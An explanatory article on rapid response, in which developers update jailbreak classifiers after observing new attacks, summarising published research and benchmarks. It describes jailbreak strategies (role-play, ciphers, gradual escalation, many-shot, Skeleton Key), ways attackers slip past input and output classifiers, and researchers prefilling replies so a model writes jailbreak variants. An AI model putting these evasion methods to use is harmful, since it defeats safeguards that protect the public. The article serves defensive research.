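# Rapid response: updating jailbreak classifiers from observed attacks

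## Why developers patch jailbreak classifiers after release

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a role, some write the request in a cipher, and some approach the forbidden subject gradually over a long conversation. Because training doesn't stop every jailbreak, developers add safety classifiers, separate models that label a prompt or an answer as allowed or blocked. People find ways past the classifiers too. Rapid response means finding new jailbreaks after deployment and quickly updating the safeguards to block every jailbreak that uses the same strategy. Peng, Michael and colleagues, a group with ties to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed this in *Rapid Response*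 (November 2024).

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work for most harmful questions in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that producing a dangerous weapon takes many steps, and that a person without scientific training cannot check whether an answer is right. They need detailed and reliable help with nearly all of the steps, so a jailbreak that works on one question is of little use to them, whereas a universal jailbreak effectively removes the model's safeguards.

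### Where a classifier sits

An input classifier scores the prompt before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer while the model is still writing it. In Sharma and colleagues' design, the output classifier rescores the answer at every token (a word or part of a word), and the system cuts the answer off if the score goes too high. Many systems use both kinds of classifier. Peng and colleagues used only input classifiers, because these add little delay and let the answer stream to the user.

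A classifier that checks only the prompt or only the answer can be evaded. Attackers have hidden harmful requests from input classifiers by scattering the pieces through a long and otherwise harmless text. They have evaded output classifiers by telling the model to answer in substitute words that make sense only to someone who has read the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found both weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier classifiers and replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with its prompt. Hired attackers then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is about half the rate, although two vulnerabilities are too few for a reliable ratio. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

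Besides these live checks, a developer may run an offline monitor, a slower and stronger check on conversations after the model has answered. It runs too late to block that answer, but it can alert the developer to a jailbreak nobody has reported.

### Two error rates and a threshold

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks. The classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses.

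Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 200 jailbreak attempts, all of which would succeed without it, and on 1,000 harmless requests. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Classifier | Threshold | Jailbreaks that succeed | Attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 50 of 200 | 25% | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Original | 0.5 | 10 of 200 | 5% | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
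| Retrained | 0.8 | 10 of 200 | 5% | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold stops 40 more jailbreaks, but 28 more harmless users don't get an answer. Retraining changes the scores themselves, so the developer can stop the same 40 jailbreaks without blocking those 28 users. This is the goal of rapid response. Both methods lower the attack success rate, so a low rate means little without the false positive rate.

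In real systems, blocking more jailbreaks can mean refusing many more ordinary requests. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their own attack tests. A model that relied on its safety training alone gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both input and output classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because the attackers had already reworded their questions to get past the classifiers. But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. A later version, built to block chemical-weapons questions, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and on a separate automated test it cut attack success from 86% to under 5%. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported a system that flagged 0.05% of live traffic.

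### Fixed and patched safeguards

Most jailbreak research has aimed to build a fixed safeguard, which the developer attacks hard before release and hopes will resist later attacks. Sharma and colleagues, for example, invited 405 people to break their prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none obtained adequate answers to all ten test questions.

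Peng and colleagues instead expect any safeguard to fail at some point, and think the developer should prepare to repair it. One reason was that outsiders had often broken recent language model defences in public within hours of release. Peng and colleagues give the example of representation rerouting, which alters a model's internal workings to remove its ability to produce harmful text. The other reason came from computer vision, where researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them, since the early 2010s. A decade of work and thousands of papers on defences had brought "limited progress", a phrase they take from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Often an existing attack, after some tuning, was enough to defeat a new defence.

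Later evidence has mostly supported this pessimism. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for the majority. They succeeded every time against the rerouting defence. They also tested four stand-alone detectors of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). They got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

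These attackers had large computing budgets, and in the detector tests they could see the detector's confidence score, which a developer can withhold from ordinary users. Their success therefore shows that the defences can fail, but it is little evidence of how long a typical attacker would need, which matters a great deal for a patched safeguard. Nasr and colleagues also conclude that training on a fixed set of known attacks does not protect against attackers who adapt, and each individual patch is training of that kind. Defenders of rapid response can accept this, because they claim only that developers can patch quickly enough to keep each new vulnerability short-lived.

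The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the safeguards of leading developers, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined. For one system, finding a universal jailbreak took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. For another, released six months later, it took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. That is roughly what one would expect if developers had fixed the publicly known weaknesses, and AISI lists the rapid repair of universal jailbreaks among the causes of recent progress. But it also lists better safety training and live monitoring, and comparing two systems can't show how much each contributed.

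In practice the two aims overlap. Alwin Peng, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma co-wrote both the rapid response proposal and the Constitutional Classifiers paper, and the latter lists the ability to add defences against new attack patterns as a design goal. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, combines the two aims in a plan to make universal jailbreaks hard to find, identify the ones that people find anyway, and use them to improve the defences. A strong fixed classifier also leaves the repair team fewer jailbreaks to deal with. Not every repair is rapid response, however. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, and changing the architecture in this way is slower than retraining an existing classifier on new examples.

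### The four steps of the loop

Rapid response is a loop. The developer detects a new jailbreak, generates variants of it, retrains and tests the classifier, redeploys it, and waits for the next jailbreak. Each step protects users and the public only under certain conditions.

Developers have to detect a jailbreak before attackers get what they want from it. Peng and colleagues assume in their experiments that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, even if there was no time to do so while the model was writing. They do not test this assumption. Outside the laboratory, Anthropic relies on offline monitoring, a bug bounty (payments to people who report jailbreaks) and firms that watch public forums and black markets. If most of the people who find jailbreaks first are well-meaning, and if they use the same strategies as malicious users, their reports will cover the dangerous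 cases. If someone keeps a jailbreak private and the monitor misses it, the developer cannot use it to update the classifier.

The next step is proliferation, in which a language model writes many imitations of the observed jailbreak, aimed at different harmful requests, to serve as training data. These imitations have to cover future attacks too, because an attacker who is blocked will change something, such as the cipher or the fictional setting. Researchers therefore distinguish in-distribution attacks, which use the same strategy as the observed jailbreak, from out-of-distribution attacks, which alter that strategy. Anthropic acknowledges that the method is less effective against out-of-distribution attacks.

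Retraining must then lower the attack success rate for the class without raising the false positive rate much. The classifier could learn to block a style of writing rather than harmful requests. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system in use at the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies, gives the example of harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese. If every classical Chinese text in the training data were harmful, the classifier could learn to block anything written in classical Chinese, so the team adds harmless requests in the same style. The developer also has to check that the new version still blocks the attacks that the old one blocked.

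Developers can redeploy a system only if they control the copies people use. They usually do when the model runs behind their own service. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and AISI points out that users can then switch off any added monitor and the developer has no way to send out a patch.

The loop must also be quick and handle enough jailbreaks at once. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks, depending on how serious the threat is. Before Sangfor automated its process, specialists discovered an attack, analysts sorted it, annotators labelled new data, and engineers retrained and redeployed the classifier. Ming and colleagues report that this took a few days to a couple of weeks per threat and that the team could handle three or four new threats a month, while new attack variants appeared daily. A team in that position can fall behind even if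 all its fixes work.

How well rapid response works also depends on how quickly the harm can be done, which the developer doesn't control. Somebody usually has to succeed with a jailbreak before the repair begins, so the method suits harms that build up slowly. Peng and colleagues say that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single answer could directly cause substantial harm. It works better where a malicious user needs a long series of exchanges, because a repair partway through can still interrupt the work. Anthropic believes that most of the ways a model could contribute to biological or chemical weapons involve long processes and repeated questions. It bases this on consultations with biosecurity experts and withholds the details for security reasons, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

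### Adversarial training and automated red-teaming

Rapid response resembles adversarial training, an established method in which a developer trains a model on attacks, usually before release, so that it learns to withstand them. In rapid response, the developer also trains on attacks, but only after they turn up in use. The first people to use a jailbreak successfully therefore get their answers, but the developer can focus on attacks that have worked against the deployed system instead of guessing which ones will.

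Automated red-teaming and proliferation both use a language model to generate attacks. Red-teaming rewards novelty and variety, so it may uncover a weakness before any outsider does. In proliferation, the model is asked to stay close to an example, which can only widen the protection around a weakness that somebody has already exposed. In practice, the two techniques can look very similar. While preparing their classifiers for release, Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and asked it to write new attacks, which is not far from proliferation. Peng and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, and expect the most benefit against attackers who alter a jailbreak after the developer has blocked it.

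## How a few observed jailbreaks become a retrained classifier

Proliferation can produce about a thousand variants from a single observed jailbreak. The developer then has to use those variants to update the safeguard.

### Generating the variants

Peng and colleagues gave Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one observed jailbreak and one new harmful goal. They told it to briefly summarise the jailbreak's strategy, then write a new prompt that used the same strategy and structure to reach the new goal. Writing the summary first makes the model identify the attack's elements before imitating them. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each strategy, spread evenly over different harmful goals.

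Each request to the model contained only one observed jailbreak, even when the researchers had more, because they assumed that a defender cannot tell which jailbreaks use the same strategy. That assumption is realistic for the first hours after a discovery, but it means the model has to infer which parts of a jailbreak matter without comparing several examples to find what they have in common.

Models with safety training also tend to refuse to write jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues avoided this by writing the start of the model's reply themselves. Sharma and colleagues generated training data with a language model that had never been trained to refuse. When an observed jailbreak was too long for the model's input, Peng and colleagues cut turns from the beginning until it fit. If a jailbreak approaches its subject gradually, those early turns are part of its strategy, so the variants may lose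 some of it.

Suppose that a user gets forbidden instructions by asking the model to play a retired criminal who is teaching an apprentice. The developer picks ten harmful topics and asks for a hundred variants on each, with the characters, setting and wording changing every time. If this works, the 1,000 variants share only the role-play and a harmful request. But a variant sometimes loses the role-play, the harmful request or both. The examples in this table are invented.

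| What the variant keeps | Example | What the classifier learns if the developer labels it as an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and harmful goal | A retired forger teaches an apprentice to fake passports | To block the strategy on a new topic |
| Strategy only | A retired forger tells an apprentice about a famous trial | To block harmless role-play |
| Harmful goal only | A plain request for help with faking a passport | Little, because the old classifier probably blocks it already |
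| Neither | A question about renewing a passport | To block ordinary questions |

Peng and colleagues report many unfaithful variants, and the two they print both kept the strategy but lost the harmful goal. In one, a request for bomb-making instructions became a request for a device to warn a neighbourhood of an emergency. In the other, a request for help breaking into a computer network became a question about secure access to one. This second variant was encoded, so a person checking the data would have had to decode it to notice the change. The safety training of the model that wrote the variants may have made the requests milder.

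They don't describe removing such failures. Their training sets contained about as many attack examples as the attempts they had made, which suggests that most of the failures stayed in. Sharma and colleagues used another language model to filter refusals out of their synthetic data. A stricter check would be to send each variant to an unprotected model and keep only those that get a harmful answer, but this requires another model call and another judgement for every variant.

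Some failures do little damage. One variant that Peng and colleagues present as faithful was meant to ask about identity theft but asks about self-harm. The label "attack" is still correct, so the classifier learns nothing false from it.

### Five ways to use the variants

Peng and colleagues compared five methods of updating a safeguard. All five used the observed jailbreaks, the variants and a set of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of queries people sent to ChatGPT.

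**Regular expressions.** A regular expression is a pattern that a program searches for in text, such as a certain phrase followed by any number. Peng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one for every jailbreak and variant. A program then checked that the pattern matched the attack and didn't match any prompt in a fixed harmless set. If the pattern failed, the program sent the model the reason and had it try again, up to five times in all. The finished system blocked any prompt that matched at least one pattern, so adding a pattern can raise the false positive rate but never lower it. Patterns run quickly and a person can read them, but they match wording rather than meaning, so an attacker may evade them by rephrasing.

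**Logistic regression on embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Logistic regression gives each number in the list a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the prompt is an attack:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the embedding, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training adjusts w and b until attacks score high and harmless prompts score low. Peng and colleagues counted an error on a harmless prompt five times as heavily as an error on an attack, which makes the classifier more likely to let doubtful prompts through. This training takes very little compute because it leaves the embedding model unchanged and fits only a few hundred numbers, but the classifier can use only distinctions that the embedding already captures.

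Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar method, the linear probe, which uses the protected model's internal activations instead of the embedding. Their best probe resisted attacks almost as well as separate classifier models. Training on more than about a quarter of their data didn't improve it further, so a probe should be quick to retrain. However, they labeled its training data with a larger classifier that they had already fine-tuned, so a developer copying this method would have to update that classifier first.

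**Examples in the guard's prompt.** The classifier, or "guard", in these experiments was Meta's Llama Guard 2, a language model that can learn from examples in its input. The system stores every known attack with its embedding. When a new prompt arrives, the system finds the five stored attacks with the closest embeddings and adds them to the guard's input alongside the prompt. This needs no training, and the guard can use a new attack as an example as soon as the developer stores it. But each check adds up to five extra prompts to the input, and a few long jailbreaks could use up much of Llama Guard 2's 8,192-token limit.

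**Defensive suffixes** are a sentence or two added to the end of the user's prompt, reminding the protected model of its principles and asking it to consider the request carefully. Peng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a suffix for each known attack and revise it for up to five rounds, until the attack failed and the model still answered a similar harmless prompt. They forbade suffixes that just ordered the model to refuse. Each new prompt gets the suffix written for the most similar known attack. The protected model still decides whether to answer, so the method depends on how well that model responds to the reminder.

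To fine-tune the guard, the developer trains it further on the new attacks and on harmless prompts. In Peng and colleagues' tests, this blocked more new attacks than any other method and raised refusals the least.

### The fine-tuning recipe

The training set held about 6,000 attack examples, roughly 1,000 for each of six strategies, and an equal number of harmless prompts. For GPT-4o, one of the three protected models, it held about 5,000 of each, because one strategy never worked on that model.

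An 8-billion-parameter guard is expensive to retrain in full, so Peng and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W as it is and adds a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the rank r set to 8, as in these experiments, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W, and training changes only these. The factor α controls the strength of the correction. Peng and colleagues set it to 32, so they multiplied the correction by α/r, or 4. Besides reducing the resources needed for training, LoRA makes an update easy to undo, because the developer can store the correction separately and remove it if it causes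 problems.

Training lasted one epoch, which means it used each example once. With 12,000 examples in batches of 32, the guard was adjusted slightly 375 times. Such a short run suggests that computing time won't be what delays a repair.

After training, the developer has to reset the threshold. Half of the training examples are attacks, but attacks are rare in real traffic, so the retrained guard may give higher scores to harmless and harmful prompts alike. If the developer kept the old threshold, attacks might succeed less often partly because the guard was blocking more prompts of every kind. Peng and colleagues therefore chose a new threshold at which the system refused harmless prompts as often as it had before.

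For example, suppose the old guard blocked 30 of 6,000 harmless prompts, or 0.5%. The developer scores the same prompts with the retrained guard, sorts them from highest to lowest score, and places the threshold between the 30th and the 31st. The retrained guard then also blocks 30 harmless prompts, though perhaps not the same 30. Cunningham and colleagues likewise set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts when they compared classifiers.

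Peng and colleagues set their threshold using the training data, which is a weakness. The guard had just been trained to classify those particular prompts as harmless, so it probably scored them lower than it would score harmless prompts it had never seen. A threshold that looks right on the training data will then block too many harmless new prompts. Refusals did rise slightly in their tests, as this would predict, though there may be other causes. A developer can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on harmless prompts kept out of training.

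### Why the classifier needs harmless examples

If every training example is an attack, a classifier can get them all right by blocking everything, so the training set also needs harmless examples. These have to be chosen carefully, because a classifier will use any feature that separates the two groups, including features that have nothing to do with harm.

Suppose the phrase "stay in character" appears in 600 of 6,000 attack examples and 6 of 6,000 harmless ones in the training data. About 99% of the training examples with the phrase are attacks, so it looks like excellent evidence of an attack. Now suppose the phrase appears in the same share of attacks and the same share of harmless prompts in real traffic, but only 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Out of 10 million prompts, about 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless prompts contain the phrase. If a classifier blocked every prompt with the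 phrase, about 99% of the prompts it blocked would be harmless.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines models trained to resist hostile instructions while carrying out tasks, and describes this problem for keywords and two other features. Hostile instructions often come at the end of the material a model reads, so a model may learn to treat whatever comes last as suspect. Security tasks, such as checking a user's permissions, also appear more often in attack examples than in harmless ones. A model that relies on such features refuses innocent text that fits the pattern and accepts attacks that avoid it.

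Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, tested whether prompt injection detectors mistake harmless text for attacks because of individual words. They collected words much more common in attacks than in ordinary text, such as "ignore", and had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing them. Each of the four open-source detectors they tested classified fewer than 60% of these sentences correctly, while random guessing would get 50%. One detector flagged a programmer's question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code.

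More harmless data did not solve the problem. Li and Liu trained their own detector on 61,089 harmless examples and 15,666 attacks, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a shortcut. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts around the flagged tokens and retrained the detector with these included. The retrained detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless text and the sentences with trigger words. That figure may overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4o-mini had also written the test sentences with trigger words. But the procedure is useful for rapid response, since developers can use it to find which harmless examples are missing.

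Newer guards do better on the same sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the sentences with one or two trigger words and 2.65% of those with three. Granite, the worst guard in the comparison, flagged 1.77% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Each group has only 113 sentences, so the nonzero percentages represent between 2 and 12 mistakes. The results are also weaker evidence of progress than they seem, because many of these guards detect harmful content in general and never relied as heavily on the word "ignore". Llama Guard 3 had already done well in Li and Liu's tests.

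Shortcuts can also make a classifier too lenient. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined classifiers that judge a model's answers. In two of the training sets it audited, answers to harmful requests were almost always labelled "harmless" if they contained refusal wording. Classifiers can therefore learn to treat that wording as a sign of safety, whatever else the answer contains. A developer who generates training answers with a safety-trained model can easily create this imbalance, because such models usually refuse harmful requests in similar phrases.

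In the role-play example, the developer needs harmless stories about criminals and their apprentices as well as harmless questions about tax or cooking. Sangfor's harmless texts in classical Chinese serve the same purpose. Peng and colleagues' recipe is weak here because they took harmless prompts from WildChat after filters had removed inappropriate content, and those filters probably also removed many of the borderline prompts that look most like attacks.

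Resetting the threshold doesn't fix this either. If harmless role-play about crime makes up 0.1% of traffic, a guard could block all of it, including requests from novelists, and the overall false positive rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points and still look fine. To catch this, the developer has to measure the false positive rate separately on harmless prompts that use the same style as the jailbreak.

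### Changing the rules instead of the examples

Sharma and colleagues update their classifiers using a written "constitution" that lists restricted categories, such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model generates requests and answers for each category, and other steps translate and paraphrase them and combine them with known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the constitution, generates new data and retrains the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted categories essential for limiting needless refusals.

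Some classifiers can be updated without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of text, reason about whether the text breaks the policy, and return a decision. Developers can change a rule by editing the policy, whereas an ordinary classifier infers the rules only from labelled examples and has to be retrained when a rule changes.

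OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends four parts for a policy: instructions on how to answer, definitions of terms, criteria for what breaks the policy and what doesn't, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. To deal with the role-play jailbreak, a developer could add a criterion that a fictional setting doesn't excuse usable instructions, then include the forger who teaches forgery as an example of a violation and the forger who remembers a trial as an example of permitted content. If the model applies them correctly, these additions would replace fine-tuning on a thousand variants.

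A developer can add new subjects in the same way. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies on teenage safety as text for these models. Anyone using gpt-oss-safeguard could adopt them without collecting labelled examples.

According to the user guide, developers can update policies "instantly". OpenAI based the public models on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and says only that changing that tool's policies in live products takes less time than retraining a classifier. It doesn't state either time. It is also comparing the tool with classifiers trained on thousands of examples that people collect and label by hand. Proliferation removes much of that work, and the fine-tuning run in Peng and colleagues' recipe is short. Both kinds of update still need testing before release, so the difference in speed may be smaller than OpenAI's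 description implies.

Accuracy is a bigger concern, because OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model judged a text correctly under several policies at once in 46.3% of cases, and Safety Reasoner did so in 52.2%. The test is strict, since one wrong judgement makes the whole case wrong, but the user guide also reports that accuracy falls a little with each policy the developer adds. The guide suggests a policy length of 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, which a developer who adds a paragraph after every new jailbreak will soon exceed.

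*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply rules that depend on each other. Each model received a conversation and a policy and had to list every rule the conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got the list exactly right in 38.6% of cases. With exceptions and conditions added, which brought the average policy to about 29 rules, it was exactly right in 2.0%. GPT-5.5, a much more capable general model, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%. The tests did not involve jailbreaks, and a classifier that only has to decide whether to block has an easier task. The results are still relevant because patches tend to add exceptions and conditions, such as allowing fiction unless it contains usable instructions.

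The models struggled partly because they had to handle the whole policy at once. When Zhang and colleagues had the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model judge one rule at a time, with the related exceptions supplied, its score on the policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. But this requires a separate judgement for each rule, which takes more compute. They also found that models matched keywords without checking the context. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had only quoted or denied as the chatbot's own. So a classifier that reads the rules can still take the kind of shortcut that Li and Liu found.

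Newer systems try to improve on this. *CourtGuard* (2026) has several instances of a language model argue over whether a text breaks a policy, with each argument tied to a passage in the policy, and the method works with different underlying models. For *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge the actions of AI agents under policies of 1 to 100 rules. Their training data paired the same behaviour with different policies, so a model had to read the policy to answer correctly. Their 4-billion-parameter model made the correct yes-or-no decision in 89.3% of cases on their own test and in 71.8% on DynaBench, an outside test. The DynaBench result is a better guide to how such a model would handle a policy its developers hadn't anticipated.

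The two kinds of update suit different failures. Editing the policy works best when the classifier can interpret the text but applies the wrong rule or has no rule for the case. It helps less when the classifier can't interpret the text, for example because the request is in a cipher the model reads badly. Fine-tuning can teach a classifier patterns that are hard to describe in words, and a fine-tuned classifier costs less to run. Sharma and colleagues tried classifiers that used only written instructions, then moved to fine-tuned ones, partly for the lower running cost and partly because training let them fix weaknesses systematically.

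The computing that safety reasoning requires also limits where a policy edit can help. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of its total computing on this kind of reasoning. To save computing in fields such as biology, it first runs a small, fast classifier that picks out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content. If a jailbreak hides its subject well enough to get past the classifier, Safety Reasoner never examines it, so a better policy doesn't help and OpenAI would have to retrain the classifier.

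## Benchmark tests of how much a single update blocks

Peng and colleagues built the benchmark RapidResponseBench to measure how many new attacks a safeguard blocks after one update. A simulated developer observes a few successful jailbreaks from each of six strategies and updates the safeguard. The benchmark then measures the success rate of new attacks and the share of harmless prompts that the updated system refuses.

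### Six strategies and their altered versions

The attacks come from EasyJailbreak, a toolkit that automates published jailbreak methods. All six strategies are "black-box", meaning an attacker only has to send prompts and read the answers. For the out-of-distribution test, Peng and colleagues altered each strategy as an attacker might once the original stopped working.

| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
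|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies | Also translates, misspells or breaks up some words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program for the model to complete | Hides it in a paragraph instead |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to attach a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing | Also asks the model to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers | Uses more examples |
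| Crescendo | Leads a conversation gradually to the forbidden subject | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a simple code | Uses a different code |

Peng and colleagues drew three sets of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. They used one set to produce the observed jailbreaks and the other two for the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. No request appears in more than one set, so a classifier can't do well by memorising requests. It may still benefit a little from having seen similar ones, because AdvBench contains several nearly identical requests for bomb-making instructions.

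The three protected models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 2 checked every prompt before it reached the model. Many-shot attacks failed at first because the guard detected the harmful examples in them, so Peng and colleagues added text that also misled the guard. The strategy still never worked on GPT-4o, so they excluded that pairing. This left 17 pairings of a strategy with a model, or at most 1,700 attempts in each test.

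The researchers used another language model, based on Llama-3-70B, to check whether each attack had obtained a harmful answer. They measured false refusals with prompts from WildChat, which was also the source of the harmless training data.

### Results after one observed example

After observing one jailbreak from each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on in-distribution attacks and by 93.6% on out-of-distribution attacks. These are averages over the three protected models. Peng and colleagues also give the results as factors, more than 240 and more than 15. To convert a percentage into a factor, divide 1 by the share of attacks that still succeed:

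factor = 1 / (1 − reduction)

For the out-of-distribution attacks, the factor is 1 / 0.064, or about 15.6. For the in-distribution attacks, it is 1 / 0.004, or 250, but 99.6% is rounded, so the exact factor could be anything from about 222 to 286.

Of every 1,000 attacks that would have worked before the update, about 4 still work if the attacker repeats the observed strategy and about 64 if the attacker uses the altered version. About 16 times as many attacks therefore still work in the second case, even though the two percentages look similar.

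The remaining danger also depends on how many attacks worked before the update, which can be roughly estimated from another result. After the update, the average attack success rate over both tests was about 1.3%. If the tests count equally and started from similar rates, a little under 40% of attacks worked before the update. The update would then have cut the success rate to about 0.15% in distribution and 2.4% out of distribution.

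On this estimate, the in-distribution factor depends on two or three successful attacks out of 1,700. If 650 attempts succeeded before the update, two successes afterwards would give a factor of 325, and three would give 217. The out-of-distribution factor is more reliable, because it would depend on about 40 successes. It is also more relevant to an attacker who changes the attack after being blocked.

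### Why the other methods fell behind

All five update methods lowered the attack success rate in both tests and somewhat increased refusals of harmless prompts. On in-distribution attacks, regular expressions came closest to fine-tuning, cutting the success rate more than 15-fold after one example per strategy. They lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the fine-tuned guard did.

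The way the toolkit writes attacks probably explains this. A program that produces a hundred attacks with one strategy tends to reuse the same surrounding text and change only the harmful request. A pattern that matches the surrounding text then catches nearly all of them, whatever the request. But if the attacker hides the request in a paragraph instead of a table, or switches to another code, that text changes and the pattern no longer matches. For example, a pattern for long rows of numbers won't match a message in Morse code.

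If simple text matching can cut attack success more than 15-fold, the 99.6% result on the in-distribution test partly measures whether the safeguard recognises a toolkit's templates. That is still useful, because many jailbreak users have probably copied the jailbreak from someone else and changed only the question, but it is weaker evidence that the update has blocked an entire attack class.

Logistic regression on embeddings also did worse on the altered versions. It used a small embedding model, which probably captures little of an encoded message's meaning. Llama Guard 2 with examples in its prompt held up better, perhaps because it is a full language model and can compare more than the wording of the new prompt and the examples.

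Defensive suffixes sometimes did better on the altered attacks than on the originals. Peng and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps some alterations make the attack harder for the protected model to follow, and under this method that model itself decides whether to answer.

### The effect of more variants and better models

Peng and colleagues then varied the proliferation step, still with one observed jailbreak per strategy. They made between 0 and 1,000 attempts to write variants for each strategy and measured the average attack success rate across both tests. When they had few or no variants, they repeated the existing examples until the training set reached its usual size. This kept the amount of training data constant, so the comparison shows the effect of more varied examples.

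The fine-tuned guard let about 12% of attacks succeed without variants and about 1.3% with the most variants. From the rough starting rate of 40%, training on copies of a single example removed about two-thirds of the successes, and adding variants removed almost nine-tenths of the rest. Attack success rates for regular expressions and embeddings fell less, by about half.

Defensive suffixes hardly improved with more variants, but they did better than both fine-tuning and regular expressions when there were no variants. A developer who has just discovered a jailbreak could therefore use a suffix as a stopgap while generating variants and retraining the guard.

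Some of the gain from fine-tuning may have nothing to do with jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues think Llama Guard 2 had probably never been trained on WildChat. Fine-tuning taught it to recognise WildChat prompts as harmless, so the threshold could be stricter without increasing refusals on WildChat. One could measure this effect by fine-tuning a guard on WildChat and ordinary harmful requests, without the observed jailbreaks, and counting the attacks it blocks. Peng and colleagues don't report such a test.

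The number of variants mattered more than which model wrote them. Peng and colleagues compared models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. For the fine-tuned guard, replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut attack success by about 40%, which would take a rate of 2% down to 1.2%. But some more capable models did worse than less capable ones, and the other four methods barely benefited. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model's safety training, the variety of its output and its similarity to the model that produced the original attacks may all matter, none of which a general ability score measures.

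Developers may find it harder to find a model that will write variants than to find a capable one. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that they used Google's Gemini models because GPT and Claude models refused to write variants and Google lets developers adjust the safety filters.

Observing more jailbreaks also helped most methods, but most of the fine-tuned guard's improvement came from the first example. This matters because a developer may have only one example when starting the repair.

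### What the benchmark leaves out

RapidResponseBench measures how rapid a method is by the number of examples it needs, not by how long the repair takes. Other researchers also measure speed without timing it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that its guard needed a median of 2 update steps to reach its best performance on a new attack. A method that learns from one example can shorten a repair, but the developer still needs time to notice the jailbreak, check the updated guard and release it.

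The benchmark assumes that detection works and that the developer has examples of all six strategies before the update. A real developer would discover the strategies at different times.

The altered versions are easier to block than they might seem. The many-shot attacks are just longer, and Skeleton Key keeps its original instruction and adds another. The altered PAIR attacks contain translated, misspelled and broken-up words, but the guard trains on all six strategies together, and the ReNeLLM attacks in its training data already include these changes. A real attacker can pick a change that appears in none of the observed attacks.

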